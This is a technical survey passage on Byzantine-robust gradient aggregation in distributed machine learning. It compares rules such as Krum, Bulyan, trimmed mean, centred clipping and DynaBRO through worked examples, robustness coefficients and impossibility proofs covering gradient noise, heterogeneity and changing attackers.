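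Minimum-diameter averaging examines every group of n − f messages, picks the one with the smallest distance between its two furthest members, and averages the messages in it. The honest messages form one such group, so the chosen group's diameter is no larger than theirs. The chosen group also contains at least n − 2f honest messages, so any false message in it lies near an honest one. The rule is difficult to compute because the number of groups grows quickly, from 4,845 with n = 20 and f = 4 to more than ten billion with n = 50 and f = 10.

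Blanchard and colleagues considered this approach in 2017 but rejected it because it required too much computation, and proposed Krum instead. For each message, the server finds the n − f − 2 nearest other messages and adds up the squared distances to them to get a score. It then outputs the message with the lowest score. Remote messages do not enter the scores of honest ones, so two colluding workers can no longer get one's message selected by using the other's to shift the mean of all messages towards it. The server has to compute the distance between every pair of messages, 190 pairs for 20 workers, so the amount of computation grows as dn².

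Krum in this form requires n > 2f + 2. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, count one more neighbour in each score, which extends the rule to any f below n/2. The Krum coefficients given later are for this modified version.

Multi-Krum averages the m messages with the lowest scores instead of selecting one. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that their version, with the extra neighbour, is robust for any f below n/2. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and gives bounds on Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient κ, defined below.

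Bulyan (2018) addresses a weakness of distance-based rules. Suppose the honest messages scatter independently around their mean with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates. The squared distance between two of them is then about 2ds². Suppose also that a false message equals the honest mean except in one coordinate, where it is off by a. Its squared distance from an honest message is about ds² + a², so it is no farther away than another honest message as long as a is at most s√d. In a model with a million parameters, that allows an error of 1,000 standard deviations in one parameter.

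To prevent this, Bulyan first runs Krum n − 2f times, setting aside the selected message each time. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, which excludes a large error in a single coordinate. Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum because it requires n ≥ 4f + 3. The Byzantine fraction must therefore stay below a quarter, and tolerating one Byzantine worker requires at least seven workers in total.

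### Clipping instead of selecting

Centred clipping keeps every message but limits its influence. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a guess v, by default the previous round's output, and update it as follows:

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

The server uses the full difference between a message and v if its length is at most τ, and otherwise shortens it to length τ. One false message can therefore move v by at most τ/n. This takes on the order of dn operations and requires no pairwise distances. Karimireddy and colleagues found that one iteration per round is often enough in practice.

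Their guarantee covers a Byzantine fraction of at most 10 per cent. Each iteration multiplies the squared error of the starting guess by about 9.7·f/n, so the error shrinks only when f/n is below 1/9.7. The proved bound on the remaining error has a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that setting τ also requires knowing the gradient noise, and that the rule needs a starting guess whose error is known.

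Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, remove the first of these requirements. Their rule approximates the Huber estimator, a classical compromise that penalises small distances by their square, as the mean does, and large distances in proportion, as the geometric median does. The server repeats three steps:

1. Rank the messages by their distance from the current guess y.
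2. Set τ to the distance of the 2f-th furthest message.
3. Shorten any longer difference mᵢ − y to length τ, add up the differences, divide by n − f, and add the result to y.

The threshold thus comes from the messages themselves. If n > 3f, a poor starting guess only adds iterations, because each iteration multiplies the squared error by at most 2f/(n − f).

### Five messages worked by hand

The example again has n = 5, f = 1 and honest messages 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, whose mean is 1.1. The fifth worker is dishonest and sends either an extreme value, −20, or a moderate one, 0.8.

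| Rule | Output if the lie is −20 | Output if the lie is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.12 | 1.04 |
| Coordinate-wise median, geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging, Multi-Krum with m = 4 | 1.1 | 0.925 |
| Centred clipping, one step from v = 1.0 with τ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Huber-type rule, after many iterations | 0.967 | 0.967 |

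The two medians are equal because there is only one parameter. In both cases, the trimmed mean drops 1.5 and the lowest value, then averages the remaining 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. Bulyan is missing because it needs seven workers.

Krum uses n − f − 2 = 2 neighbours here. When the lie is −20, the honest messages 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 score 0.13, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.41, the lie scores about 874, and Krum selects 1.0. When the lie is 0.8, it matches an honest message, so each copy has one neighbour at distance zero and another at distance 0.2. Each copy therefore scores 0.04, and Krum selects 0.8. The modest lie triples Krum's error, from 0.1 to 0.3, but leaves the median unchanged.

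With the extra neighbour that Farhadkhani and colleagues add, Krum selects 1.1 when the false value is −20 and 1.0 when it is 0.8. This version is harder to manipulate, but a false value of 0.6 makes it select 0.8.

Minimum-diameter averaging is also more vulnerable to a false message near the honest ones than to a distant one. It recovers the exact honest mean when the false message is far away, but when the false message is 0.8, the tightest group of four leaves out the honest 1.5. Centred clipping is more vulnerable to a distant false message, because it counts every message and a distant one has the maximum influence that τ allows.

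### Mixing messages before aggregation

A pre-aggregation step changes the messages before the aggregator sees them, with the aim of bringing the honest ones closer together.

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper on heterogeneous data, shuffles the messages at random, divides them into small groups and passes each group's average to the aggregator. On average over the shuffles, averages of honest messages vary less than single honest messages. In the five-worker example with a lie of −20, groups of two might be {−20, 1.0}, {0.8, 1.5} and {1.1}. Their averages are −9.5, 1.15 and 1.1, with a median of 1.1. If a different shuffle gives {0.8, 1.0}, {1.1, 1.5} and {−20}, the median of the averages is 0.9.

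Allouah and colleagues criticise this dependence on chance. If a shuffle puts similar messages together, the group averages are as spread out as the original messages, and an attacker can do the most harm in such rounds. Grouping also raises the Byzantine fraction, because one false message corrupts its group's average. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, and groups of two, up to four of the ten averages may be false. With groups of three, most of the averages could be false, so the group size cannot exceed n/(2f).

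Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each message with the average of its n − f nearest messages, including itself. If the false message is −20, all four honest messages become 1.1 and the false one becomes −4.275, so Krum and the median both return 1.1. If the false message is 0.8, four of the five messages become 0.925 and the honest 1.5 becomes 1.1, so both rules return 0.925. Without mixing, Krum returns 0.8 and the median returns 1.0, so mixing brings Krum closer to the honest average of 1.1 but moves the median further away.

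The proof uses the fact that the n − f neighbours of an honest message include all but at most f of the n − f honest messages, so the averages of the two groups cannot be far apart. *Fixing by Mixing* uses this overlap to show that the spread of the mixed honest messages plus the squared distance their mean has drifted is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original spread. Finding the neighbours takes on the order of dn² operations, about the same as Krum.

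### Four criteria for a robust rule

Proofs that compare these rules need a definition of robustness. Researchers have replaced that definition several times since 2017, mainly because each earlier version either assumed something that training did not satisfy or measured the honest messages too crudely.

Blanchard and colleagues gave the first definition along with Krum. They assume that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g. An aggregator F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if its expected output satisfies

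⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

and if the size of the output stays under control in a technical sense that involves its second to fourth moments. The inequality means that the server's average step goes downhill.

Krum meets this definition only if the gradient noise is small compared with the gradient. If σ is the standard deviation of an honest gradient, the condition is η·σ < ‖g‖, where

η² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

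For n = 20 and f = 4, η is about 9.5, so the noise must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Larger batches can reduce the noise enough early in training, but the batch size would have to keep growing as the gradient shrinks near a minimum. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this requirement an assumption of vanishing variance and note that such assumptions often fail in practice.

The (δmax, c)-robust aggregator, which Karimireddy and colleagues defined in 2021, drops the comparison with the gradient. Suppose any two honest messages have an expected squared distance of at most ρ². The rule must then satisfy

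E ‖F − honest mean‖² ≤ c · (f/n) · ρ²

for every Byzantine fraction f/n up to a limit δmax. The error now depends on how far the honest messages lie from one another, whatever the length of the gradient. It must also fall to zero when there are no Byzantine workers. Older robust statistics, as Karimireddy and colleagues observe, looked for a high breakdown point and accepted any output that stayed finite. A median can meet that older standard and still miss the mean with no attacker present, in cases that impossibility proofs describe.

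The bound is still an average over random messages, and the definition assumes that the honest messages are independent. In 2022 Farhadkhani and colleagues removed probability altogether. Their (f, λ)-resilient averaging requires that, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F − mean of S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two members of S)

The server does not know which workers are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set of workers that might be the honest one. One can check the inequality from the definition of F, without a training run. Farhadkhani and colleagues use the inequality in a theorem that combines resilient averaging with worker momentum.

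This definition has a weakness too, because the largest distance depends only on the two most extreme honest workers. Suppose 15 of 16 honest workers send 0 and one sends 1. The largest distance is 1, the same as if half had sent 0 and half had sent 1. The average squared distance from the mean is about 0.06 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Allouah and colleagues therefore use that average in the definition that most later work has adopted. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

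‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i in S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the mean of S. The expression that κ multiplies is the honest spread. For the honest messages 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 it is 0.065.

*Fixing by Mixing* also proves that an (f, κ)-robust rule is (f, λ)-resilient with λ = √(κ/2), and that it meets the 2021 definition with c = κn/(2f). That c stays bounded as f/n shrinks only if κ shrinks in proportion to f/n. Conversely, an (f, λ)-resilient rule is guaranteed to be (f, κ)-robust only with a much looser κ = 2(n − f)λ², because the largest squared distance can be as much as 2(n − f) times the honest spread.

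The new criterion also let researchers prove stronger guarantees for old rules. In the 2022 analysis, the coordinate-wise median's λ grew with the number of workers or parameters, and was 5 for a large model with n = 20 and f = 4. Deriving λ from κ instead gives 1.89 for the same n and f, whatever the size of the model.

Bareilles and colleagues note that (f, κ)-robustness also implies the 2017 definition, still with a condition on the noise. If honest gradients have mean g and standard deviation at most σ, the expected output of an (f, κ)-robust rule lies within √κ·σ of g, so the expected step goes downhill whenever √κ·σ < ‖g‖. Krum's κ is 8 at n = 20 and f = 4, so √κ is 2.8. The corresponding factor in the original proof is 9.5, a much stronger requirement.

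### The lowest possible coefficient

No rule can have κ = 0 if it has to tolerate Byzantine workers, and the proof uses the same kind of ambiguity as the lower bound for poisoned data. Let four workers send 0 and one send 1, with f = 1. If the four zeros are the honest messages, their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 0. But perhaps the 1 is honest and one of the zeros is false. The honest mean is then 1/4, so the squared error is 1/16. The honest spread is 3/16, so κ must be at least 1/3. With n − f zeros and f ones, the same calculation gives

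κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

The bound grows without limit as f approaches n/2. At f = n/2 or more, the two interpretations can require the rule to return both 0 and 1, so no rule is robust.

### The coefficients of the main rules

The table gives the upper bounds that Allouah and colleagues proved for four rules and Gaucher and colleagues for the Huber-type rule. The columns headed "mixed" apply nearest-neighbour mixing first, which changes the coefficient to at most

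κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | n = 20, f = 4 | Mixed | n = 100, f = 4 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8.00 | 18.00 | 6.26 | 2.42 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 16.22 | 4.36 | 1.79 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 16.22 | 4.36 | 1.79 |
| Trimmed mean | (6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.67 | 7.33 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
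| Huber-type rule | 2f/(n − 3f) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Lowest possible | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | – | 0.04 | – |

The coefficients for the trimmed mean and the Huber-type rule have a factor of f, so they fall towards zero as the Byzantine fraction does. The coefficients for the other three rules do not fall below 4 or 6.

For each parameter, the trimmed mean removes the f largest and f smallest values. If q false values survive, only f − q false values can be among those removed, so at least q honest values must have been removed at each end. Every surviving false value therefore lies between two removed honest values and is no further from the honest mean than at least one of them. The whole error comes from at most 3f values.

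The proof for Krum shows that the selected message scores no worse than the average honest message and that at least n − 2f of its neighbours are honest, so it lies near the honest messages. But Krum outputs a single message, and even an honest message differs from the honest mean.

The coefficients at n = 20 and f = 4 also apply to the five-worker example, because f/n is one fifth in both. With an honest spread of 0.065, the trimmed mean's error can be at most √(2.67 × 0.065), or about 0.42. Its actual error was 0.13. Krum's error can be at most 0.72. The largest error found above was 0.3.

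Nearest-neighbour mixing makes every bound worse at n = 20 and f = 4, because the factor 8f/(n − f) is then 2. It improves the bound for Krum only when fewer than about 10 per cent of the workers are Byzantine. In theory, mixing helps by making κ shrink in proportion to f/n for rules that otherwise lack this property. The trimmed mean already has this property, and mixing does not improve its bound, yet Allouah and colleagues found that mixing improved its accuracy considerably in experiments. They suggest that an average-case analysis could explain this improvement, which their worst-case analysis does not.

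Gaucher and colleagues have since designed a mixing step with a factor of 4f/(n − f), half that of the earlier step. With n = 100 and f = 4, it would lower Krum's bound to 1.21. With n = 20 and f = 4, the factor is 1 and the step still raises the bound from 8 to 9.

The Huber-type rule has the smallest proved coefficient in the table until f reaches about 31 per cent of n, beyond which the trimmed mean has a smaller one. The Huber-type rule's guarantee extends only to a third of n, while those of the other four rules extend to half of n.

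### How far the bounds can rank the rules

One rule may have a larger upper bound than another only because its proof is weaker, so a smaller bound does not prove that a rule is better. Bareilles and colleagues make this point by defining κ* as the smallest coefficient for which the inequality holds, which means the formulas in the table are only upper bounds on each rule's κ*. Their analysis lowers the bound for Krum from 6 to about 5.83 times (n − f)/(n − 2f), which shows that the earlier bound was not tight, although others had considered it so.

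Lower bounds on κ* come from examples on which a rule performs badly. Suppose half of the honest workers send −1, the other half send 1, and every Byzantine worker sends 1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest spread is 1, but most of the messages are 1, so both medians return 1. Their κ* is therefore at least 1 whenever n − f is even. Bareilles and colleagues use a similar construction to show that Krum's κ* is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n.

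At n = 20 and f = 4, these results place κ* between 1 and 7.11 for the medians and between 1.29 and 7.77 for Krum. The trimmed mean's κ* is between 0.33 and 2.67, which overlaps with both ranges, so the proofs do not establish that it is better. The Huber-type rule's κ* is at most 1, so it is at least as good as the medians and strictly better than Krum. With 100 workers and f = 4, the trimmed mean's upper bound is 0.27 and the lower bounds for the medians and Krum are about 1, so the proofs establish that the trimmed mean is better than both.

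For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, the new lower and upper bounds are 1.33 and 4.43 in the smaller system, and 0.17 and 1.79 in the larger one. As the Byzantine fraction f/n goes to zero, the lower bound tends to 0 but the upper bound tends to 1, so it is still unknown whether Multi-Krum shares the trimmed mean's good behaviour when f/n is small.

### The cost when nobody attacks

A robust rule loses precision compared with averaging, even when every worker is honest. Krum passes on one message and discards the rest, so the server's step is roughly as noisy as a single gradient, whereas the average of 20 messages would have a twentieth of the variance. For normally distributed noise and many workers, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the median of 20 messages is about as precise as the mean of 13. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum average more of the messages and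 lose less precision.

The loss depends on the f that the operator chooses, because the server does not know how many workers are Byzantine. If the operator sets f = 4, the trimmed mean drops eight of 20 values for each parameter in every round, even if there is no attacker. With f = 0, the trimmed mean becomes the plain average, but Krum and the medians do not, and their coefficients in the table remain 6 and 4.

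When workers hold different data, a rule that discards outlying values may exclude the same honest worker with unusual data in every round. The κ inequality limits how far this shifts the output from the honest mean, but the limit is the same whether the error always affects one worker or affects all workers in turn.

### The spread that the proofs take as given

Every (f, κ) bound multiplies κ by the spread of the honest messages, which the aggregator cannot influence. A rule with a large κ can therefore have a better guarantee than one with the lowest possible κ if its honest messages are closer together. For example, with n = 20 and f = 4, the lowest possible κ is 0.33, so a rule that reached it would guarantee a squared error of at most 0.33 if the spread were 1. Krum has a κ of 8, but if the spread were 0.01, its squared error would be at most 0.08.

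The spread comes from gradient noise and heterogeneity. Ruan and colleagues show that when workers send raw gradients, noise leaves an error floor proportional to κσ², and heterogeneity adds a part proportional to κG². A better aggregator shrinks both parts by lowering κ, but only down to f/(n − 2f). Reducing the noise part further requires larger batches or a different update rule.

A bound on distance also does not restrict the direction of the error. If √(κ × spread) is larger than the true gradient, the inequality permits an output that points uphill, which Xie and colleagues exploited near the end of training. The inequality does not rule out time-coupled attacks either, because their bias can stay within the bound in every round.

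## Impossibility proofs: what no aggregation rule can do alone

Impossibility proofs identify the part of the error that would remain under any rule of a given kind. Most of them, like the lower bound on κ, use two situations in which the server receives the same messages but the right answers differ. Their assumptions about noise, memory and data differ, and these assumptions determine what a defender could change to escape the limit.

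### Median-like rules can fail with no attacker

In 2021 Karimireddy and colleagues showed that several standard rules, including the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, can miss the optimum even if every worker is honest and draws from the same data. These three rules give little or no weight to messages far from the centre.

In the simplest example, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the average of n messages has an expected squared error of 1/n. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, so their squared error is 1 however many workers there are. The two signs are equally likely, though, so these errors tend to cancel over many rounds.

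Skewed noise does more lasting harm. Suppose each data point is a number y with density 3y⁻⁴ for y ≥ 1, so most values lie just above 1 and a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5, but the median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. If the loss is (x − y)²/2, the gradient is x − y, and training with plain averaging settles at x = 1.5, where the expected loss is lowest. With many workers, the median of the gradients is zero at about x = 1.26, so training with the median stops there instead, and adding more workers does not remove the error.

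Imbalanced data can have the same effect. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before, so the first two classes made up about 75 per cent of the images. They shuffled the data, divided them equally among 16 honest workers and used mini-batches of one image. In a typical round, most gradients came from the two common classes and lay close together, and the median-like rules left out the rest. Accuracy under these rules stopped near 75 per cent because the models had learned only two of the ten digits. The test set had the same imbalance, and such a model would score about 20 per cent on a balanced one. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way, because they include gradients from the rarer classes.

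This result applies to particular rules, and a batch of one image is an extreme case. Larger batches mix the classes and make the noise more symmetric, which brings the median closer to the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that median-like rules may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks, where a few gradients are often much larger than the rest.

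Other rules avoid this failure, but every robust rule loses some accuracy when nobody attacks. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that the worst-case error without Byzantine workers grows with the number of Byzantine workers the rule can tolerate. In Ruan and colleagues' restatement, the squared error can be at least f/(n − f) times the spread of all n messages. Suppose the rule has to tolerate f = 4 Byzantine workers out of n = 20, and 16 workers send 0 while four send 1. The 16 zeros might be the only honest messages, so the rule must return 0. If all 20 workers are honest, the true mean is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04, which is f/(n − f) = 1/4 of the spread of 0.16.

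### The limit on estimating an honest mean

The lower bound κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) comes from worst-case vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error is also unavoidable when the honest messages are independent draws from one distribution, as they can be when gradient noise is random. If the expected squared distance between two honest messages is at most ρ², no aggregator can guarantee a squared error below the order of (f/n)ρ².

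Suppose n = 20, f = 4 and ρ = 1. In the first situation, all 20 workers are honest, and each sends 2.24 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is about 0.22. In the second, every honest worker sends 0, so the true mean is 0, but the attacker imitates the first situation by having some of its four workers send 2.24. This works whenever the first situation would produce at most four messages of 2.24, which happens about 96 per cent of the time. The server then cannot tell the situations apart, so whatever it returns is wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them.

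The unavoidable error depends on f/n, the fraction of workers that are Byzantine, so adding workers does not reduce it if that fraction stays the same. It is the same with 400 Byzantine workers out of 2,000 as with four out of 20. Without an attacker, going from 20 workers to 2,000 would reduce the variance of the average a hundredfold.

The construction relies on honest workers occasionally sending a large value. If every honest message lies within a distance ρ of a known centre, the server can pull any message beyond that distance back to it. Byzantine workers can then move the average by at most about (f/n)ρ, which gives a squared error of order (f/n)²ρ². *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) presents an aggregator that achieves a similar improvement, apart from ordinary sampling error, without knowing the centre. It requires a known cap on the noise of every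 honest gradient, whereas most of the literature assumes only a bounded variance.

### How a small bias accumulates

The limit on mean estimation concerns one round. Over many rounds, honest noise partly cancels, but the bias from a time-coupled attack does not.

Suppose the loss is x²/2, the step size is 0.1 and the model starts at the minimum, x = 0. In every round, the attacker shifts the aggregator's output by −0.18. If the standard deviation σ of an honest gradient is 1, this shift is hard to notice. The first step moves x to 0.018, and after ten rounds x is about 0.12. It levels off at 0.18, where the true gradient cancels the bias.

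If the loss is μx²/2 and the gradient bias has size b, the model settles at a distance b/μ from the minimum, where the loss is b²/(2μ) too high. According to Dorfman and colleagues, Byzantine workers can hide a bias of order σ√(f/n) in the noise, so the excess loss is of order (f/n)σ²/μ. A flatter loss has a smaller μ, so the same bias moves the model further from the minimum.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant method leaves an error of this order on some strongly convex problem, meaning one whose loss has a curvature of at least μ everywhere. The proof constructs such a problem for any given method and compares two training runs. The numbers below use n = 200, f = 40, σ = 1 and μ = 1.

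1. In run A, all 200 workers are honest and the loss is x²/2 − 0.183x, with its minimum at 0.183. An honest gradient is x − 5.48 with probability 1/30 and x otherwise, which is correct on average and has a variance just below 1.
2. In run B, the loss is x²/2, with its minimum at 0. The 160 honest workers compute exact gradients and always send x.
3. In each round of run B, the attacker draws at random how many workers would have sent x − 5.48 in run A. It has that many of its own 40 workers send this value, and the others send x.
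4. In both runs, the server therefore receives about seven rare messages and 193 ordinary ones per round. If it ignores who sent them, the two runs look the same.
5. A permutation-invariant method consequently ends at the same model in both runs. That model is at least 0.09 away from the minimum in one of them.

The runs differ in which workers send the rare messages. After 1,000 rounds of run A, each of the 200 workers has sent about 33 of them. In run B, 40 workers have sent about 167 each and the other 160 have sent none. A server can use this difference by averaging each worker's messages over time. In run A, every worker's average is about 0.18 below x. In run B, 160 averages equal x and 40 are about 0.91 below it. The median of these averages is close to the true gradient in both runs, even though the median of each round's messages is wrong in run A.

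The theorem requires f to be at least 4(1 + log t) for t rounds, so that the attacker almost always has enough workers to imitate the noise. That is at least 32 Byzantine workers for 1,000 rounds and 60 for a million. Most experiments use far fewer, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but the problem appears in such experiments too. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them running A Little Is Enough, every robust aggregator they tested lost considerable accuracy without worker momentum.

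### The result requires memory of individual workers

Every rule that uses only the current round's messages is permutation-invariant, including all the rules whose coefficients the single-round proofs bound. Some methods with memory are also permutation-invariant, such as centred clipping and server momentum, which use past outputs but don't record which worker sent which message. To avoid the bound at a fixed noise level, a method has to link each worker's current message to its earlier ones.

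Worker momentum makes this connection, but the theorem shows only that methods without such memory fail on at least one problem, not which methods with memory succeed. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) list several other approaches with convergence proofs, including variance reduction, tests that validate workers' gradients, and checks that repeat workers' computations. Filtering workers based on their history is another option.

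Tupitsa and colleagues also proved a weaker guarantee for worker momentum than for random checks of workers' computations. They studied a class of problems that includes training two models with opposing goals, as in generative adversarial networks. With momentum, they could prove only that training approaches the neighbourhood of a solution, and only larger batches shrink this neighbourhood. With random checks, which require workers to have access to the same data, they proved convergence to any desired accuracy, even with a batch size of one. Momentum did improve accuracy in their experiments, so its weaker guarantee may reflect the difficulty of the proof.

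A defender can also keep a memoryless rule and reduce σ² with larger batches. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that a run of T rounds would need batches of order T to make the bias small enough. Each worker would then compute on the order of T² gradients. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 million gradients per worker, compared with 10,000 in plain SGD.

### Differing data lower the breakdown point

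Memory of individual workers and larger batches help against gradient noise, but not against heterogeneity. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) derives the limit that heterogeneity imposes in terms of the constants G and B.

Their first result concerns the breakdown point, the Byzantine fraction beyond which no guarantee is possible. When B = 0 it is the familiar 1/2. In general, a guarantee is possible only if

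f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose five of 20 workers are Byzantine. Ten workers have data that carry no information about the parameter x, so their gradients are always zero. Five have the loss x²/2, which is minimised at x = 0, and the last five have the loss (x − z)²/2, which is minimised at x = z. Either of these groups of five could be the Byzantine workers, and in both cases they follow the protocol exactly. The server receives the same messages either way, so it cannot determine whether the right answer is 0 or z.

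In this example, the honest workers' gradients satisfy the heterogeneity condition with G = 0 and B² = 2. If the honest workers are the ten with zero gradients and the five whose losses are minimised at z, the mean gradient is (x − z)/3 and the average squared distance from it is 2(x − z)²/9, which is twice the squared mean. This holds for any z, so the two possible answers can be arbitrarily far apart. Although fifteen of the twenty workers are honest, only five of the ten with any information about x are honest.

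Below the breakdown point the error is finite, but it does not vanish. Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

(G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

The table gives this floor for n = 20 and f = 4.

| B² | Breakdown point | Floor on the squared gradient | Floor on the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.083 G² | 0.29 G |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 G² | 0.5 G |

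Raising B² from 0 to 2 triples the lower bound on the squared gradient. With B² = 2, no guarantee is possible if there is a fifth Byzantine worker, whereas with B² = 0 the server could in principle tolerate nine.

No update rule removes this floor. The proof uses exact gradients, so there is no noise for momentum or larger batches to reduce. Each worker has the same loss in both situations and only which workers are honest differs, so each sends the same messages throughout the run. Remembering who sent which message therefore doesn't help either. Consistent with this, Ruan and colleagues conclude that particular momentum methods have the same heterogeneity floor with and without momentum.

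### How close known methods come to the limit

Allouah and colleagues also proved that plain gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust aggregator reaches a squared gradient of at most κG²/(1 − κB²) after enough rounds, if κB² < 1. With the lowest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), this bound is exactly four times the lower bound and has the same breakdown point. Gaucher and colleagues find it surprising that, with exact gradients, a method that ignores workers' identities can come within a constant factor of the best possible error. A method needs to track identities to achieve this only when the gradients are noisy.

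Known rules do not reach the lowest possible coefficient κ, so some cases remain unresolved. With n = 20 and B² = 2, the condition κB² < 1 requires a κ below 0.5. The Huber-type rule has a proved κ of 0.29 for two Byzantine workers, 0.55 for three and 1 for four, so its guarantee covers at most two. The impossibility proof rules out tolerating five Byzantine workers, but neither result settles whether three or four can be tolerated.

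B is difficult to measure. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition always holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the greatest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ describes how steeply the overall loss rises. If L is ten times μ, then B² = 19 and the breakdown point is about 5 per cent. The true B² may be much smaller, so the system may not fail at that point.

Their experiments support a breakdown point below one half but do not test the formula precisely. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that flipped the signs of their gradients. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This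 matches the breakdown point for B² = 2, but the failure of four methods does not prove that every method would fail. In a least-squares task with very different data, nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean trained successfully with three Byzantine workers out of ten. The theorem guarantees only that some hard problem exists for each G and B, and a given dataset may be easier.

### When the Byzantine workers change

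Methods that keep a history of each worker's messages rely on the same workers staying Byzantine throughout, as Karimireddy and colleagues assume. If the attacker can choose different workers in every round, it can spread the rare messages of run B evenly over all 200 workers. Even a server with complete records then cannot distinguish the two runs, so the error of order (f/n)σ²/μ applies to every method in their setting.

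Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that a Byzantine worker cannot return under a new name. Registration does not help if an attacker briefly takes over a registered machine, or if a machine malfunctions intermittently. Phones that join and leave a training run also change the set of Byzantine workers from round to round.

Another way to avoid the problem is to repeat computations, so that the server can compare several workers' results for the same computation within one round. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, studied defences that use this redundancy, including against all-knowing attackers who control different workers in every round. On CIFAR-10, they report accuracy 25 per cent higher than that of earlier methods under the most sophisticated attacks, averaged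 over strong and weak attackers. Like other replication schemes, these defences require several workers to hold the same data.

DynaBRO, the method of Dorfman and colleagues, needs no repeated data and uses only a short history. In each round, it gathers enough gradients from every worker to reduce the bias before the model moves on:

1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
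2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current parameters. If J = 3, it computes eight.
3. The server applies a robust aggregator three times: to the workers' single gradients, to their averages over half of the 2ᴶ gradients, and to their averages over all of them. Call the outputs a, b and c.
4. The server takes a step in the direction a + 2ᴶ(c − b).

The factor 2ᴶ offsets the small probability of drawing a large J. On average over J, the intermediate outputs cancel, leaving the output the server would get from batches of about T gradients. The bias is therefore as small as with batches of that size, although the average number of gradients per round grows only as log T. Because 2ᴶ could also magnify a false message, a filter checks whether *b* and *c* are further apart than noise would explain. If they are, the server uses only *a*.

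Each step depends only on gradients from the current round, so the Byzantine workers can change between rounds without doing harm. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which allows the identities to change after every gradient. DynaBRO has difficulty only when they change partway through a round. If this happens in at most about √T of the T rounds, for example 100 out of 10,000, the method converges almost as fast as the best methods do with fixed identities. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the share of affected rounds. The error still tends to zero if that share tends to zero, but if 5 per cent of rounds are affected however long training runs, the proven bound on the error stays above zero.

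The guarantee requires stronger assumptions than most in the field. All workers must draw their data from the same distribution, fewer than half may be Byzantine at any time, and the noise in every honest worker's gradient must stay below a bound available to the server.

Worker momentum is especially vulnerable when workers switch between honest and malicious, because a worker that has become honest still sends an average that includes its earlier false gradients. Dorfman and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this with only about √T switches, a number DynaBRO can withstand. It is an open question whether a filter like DynaBRO's could protect momentum.

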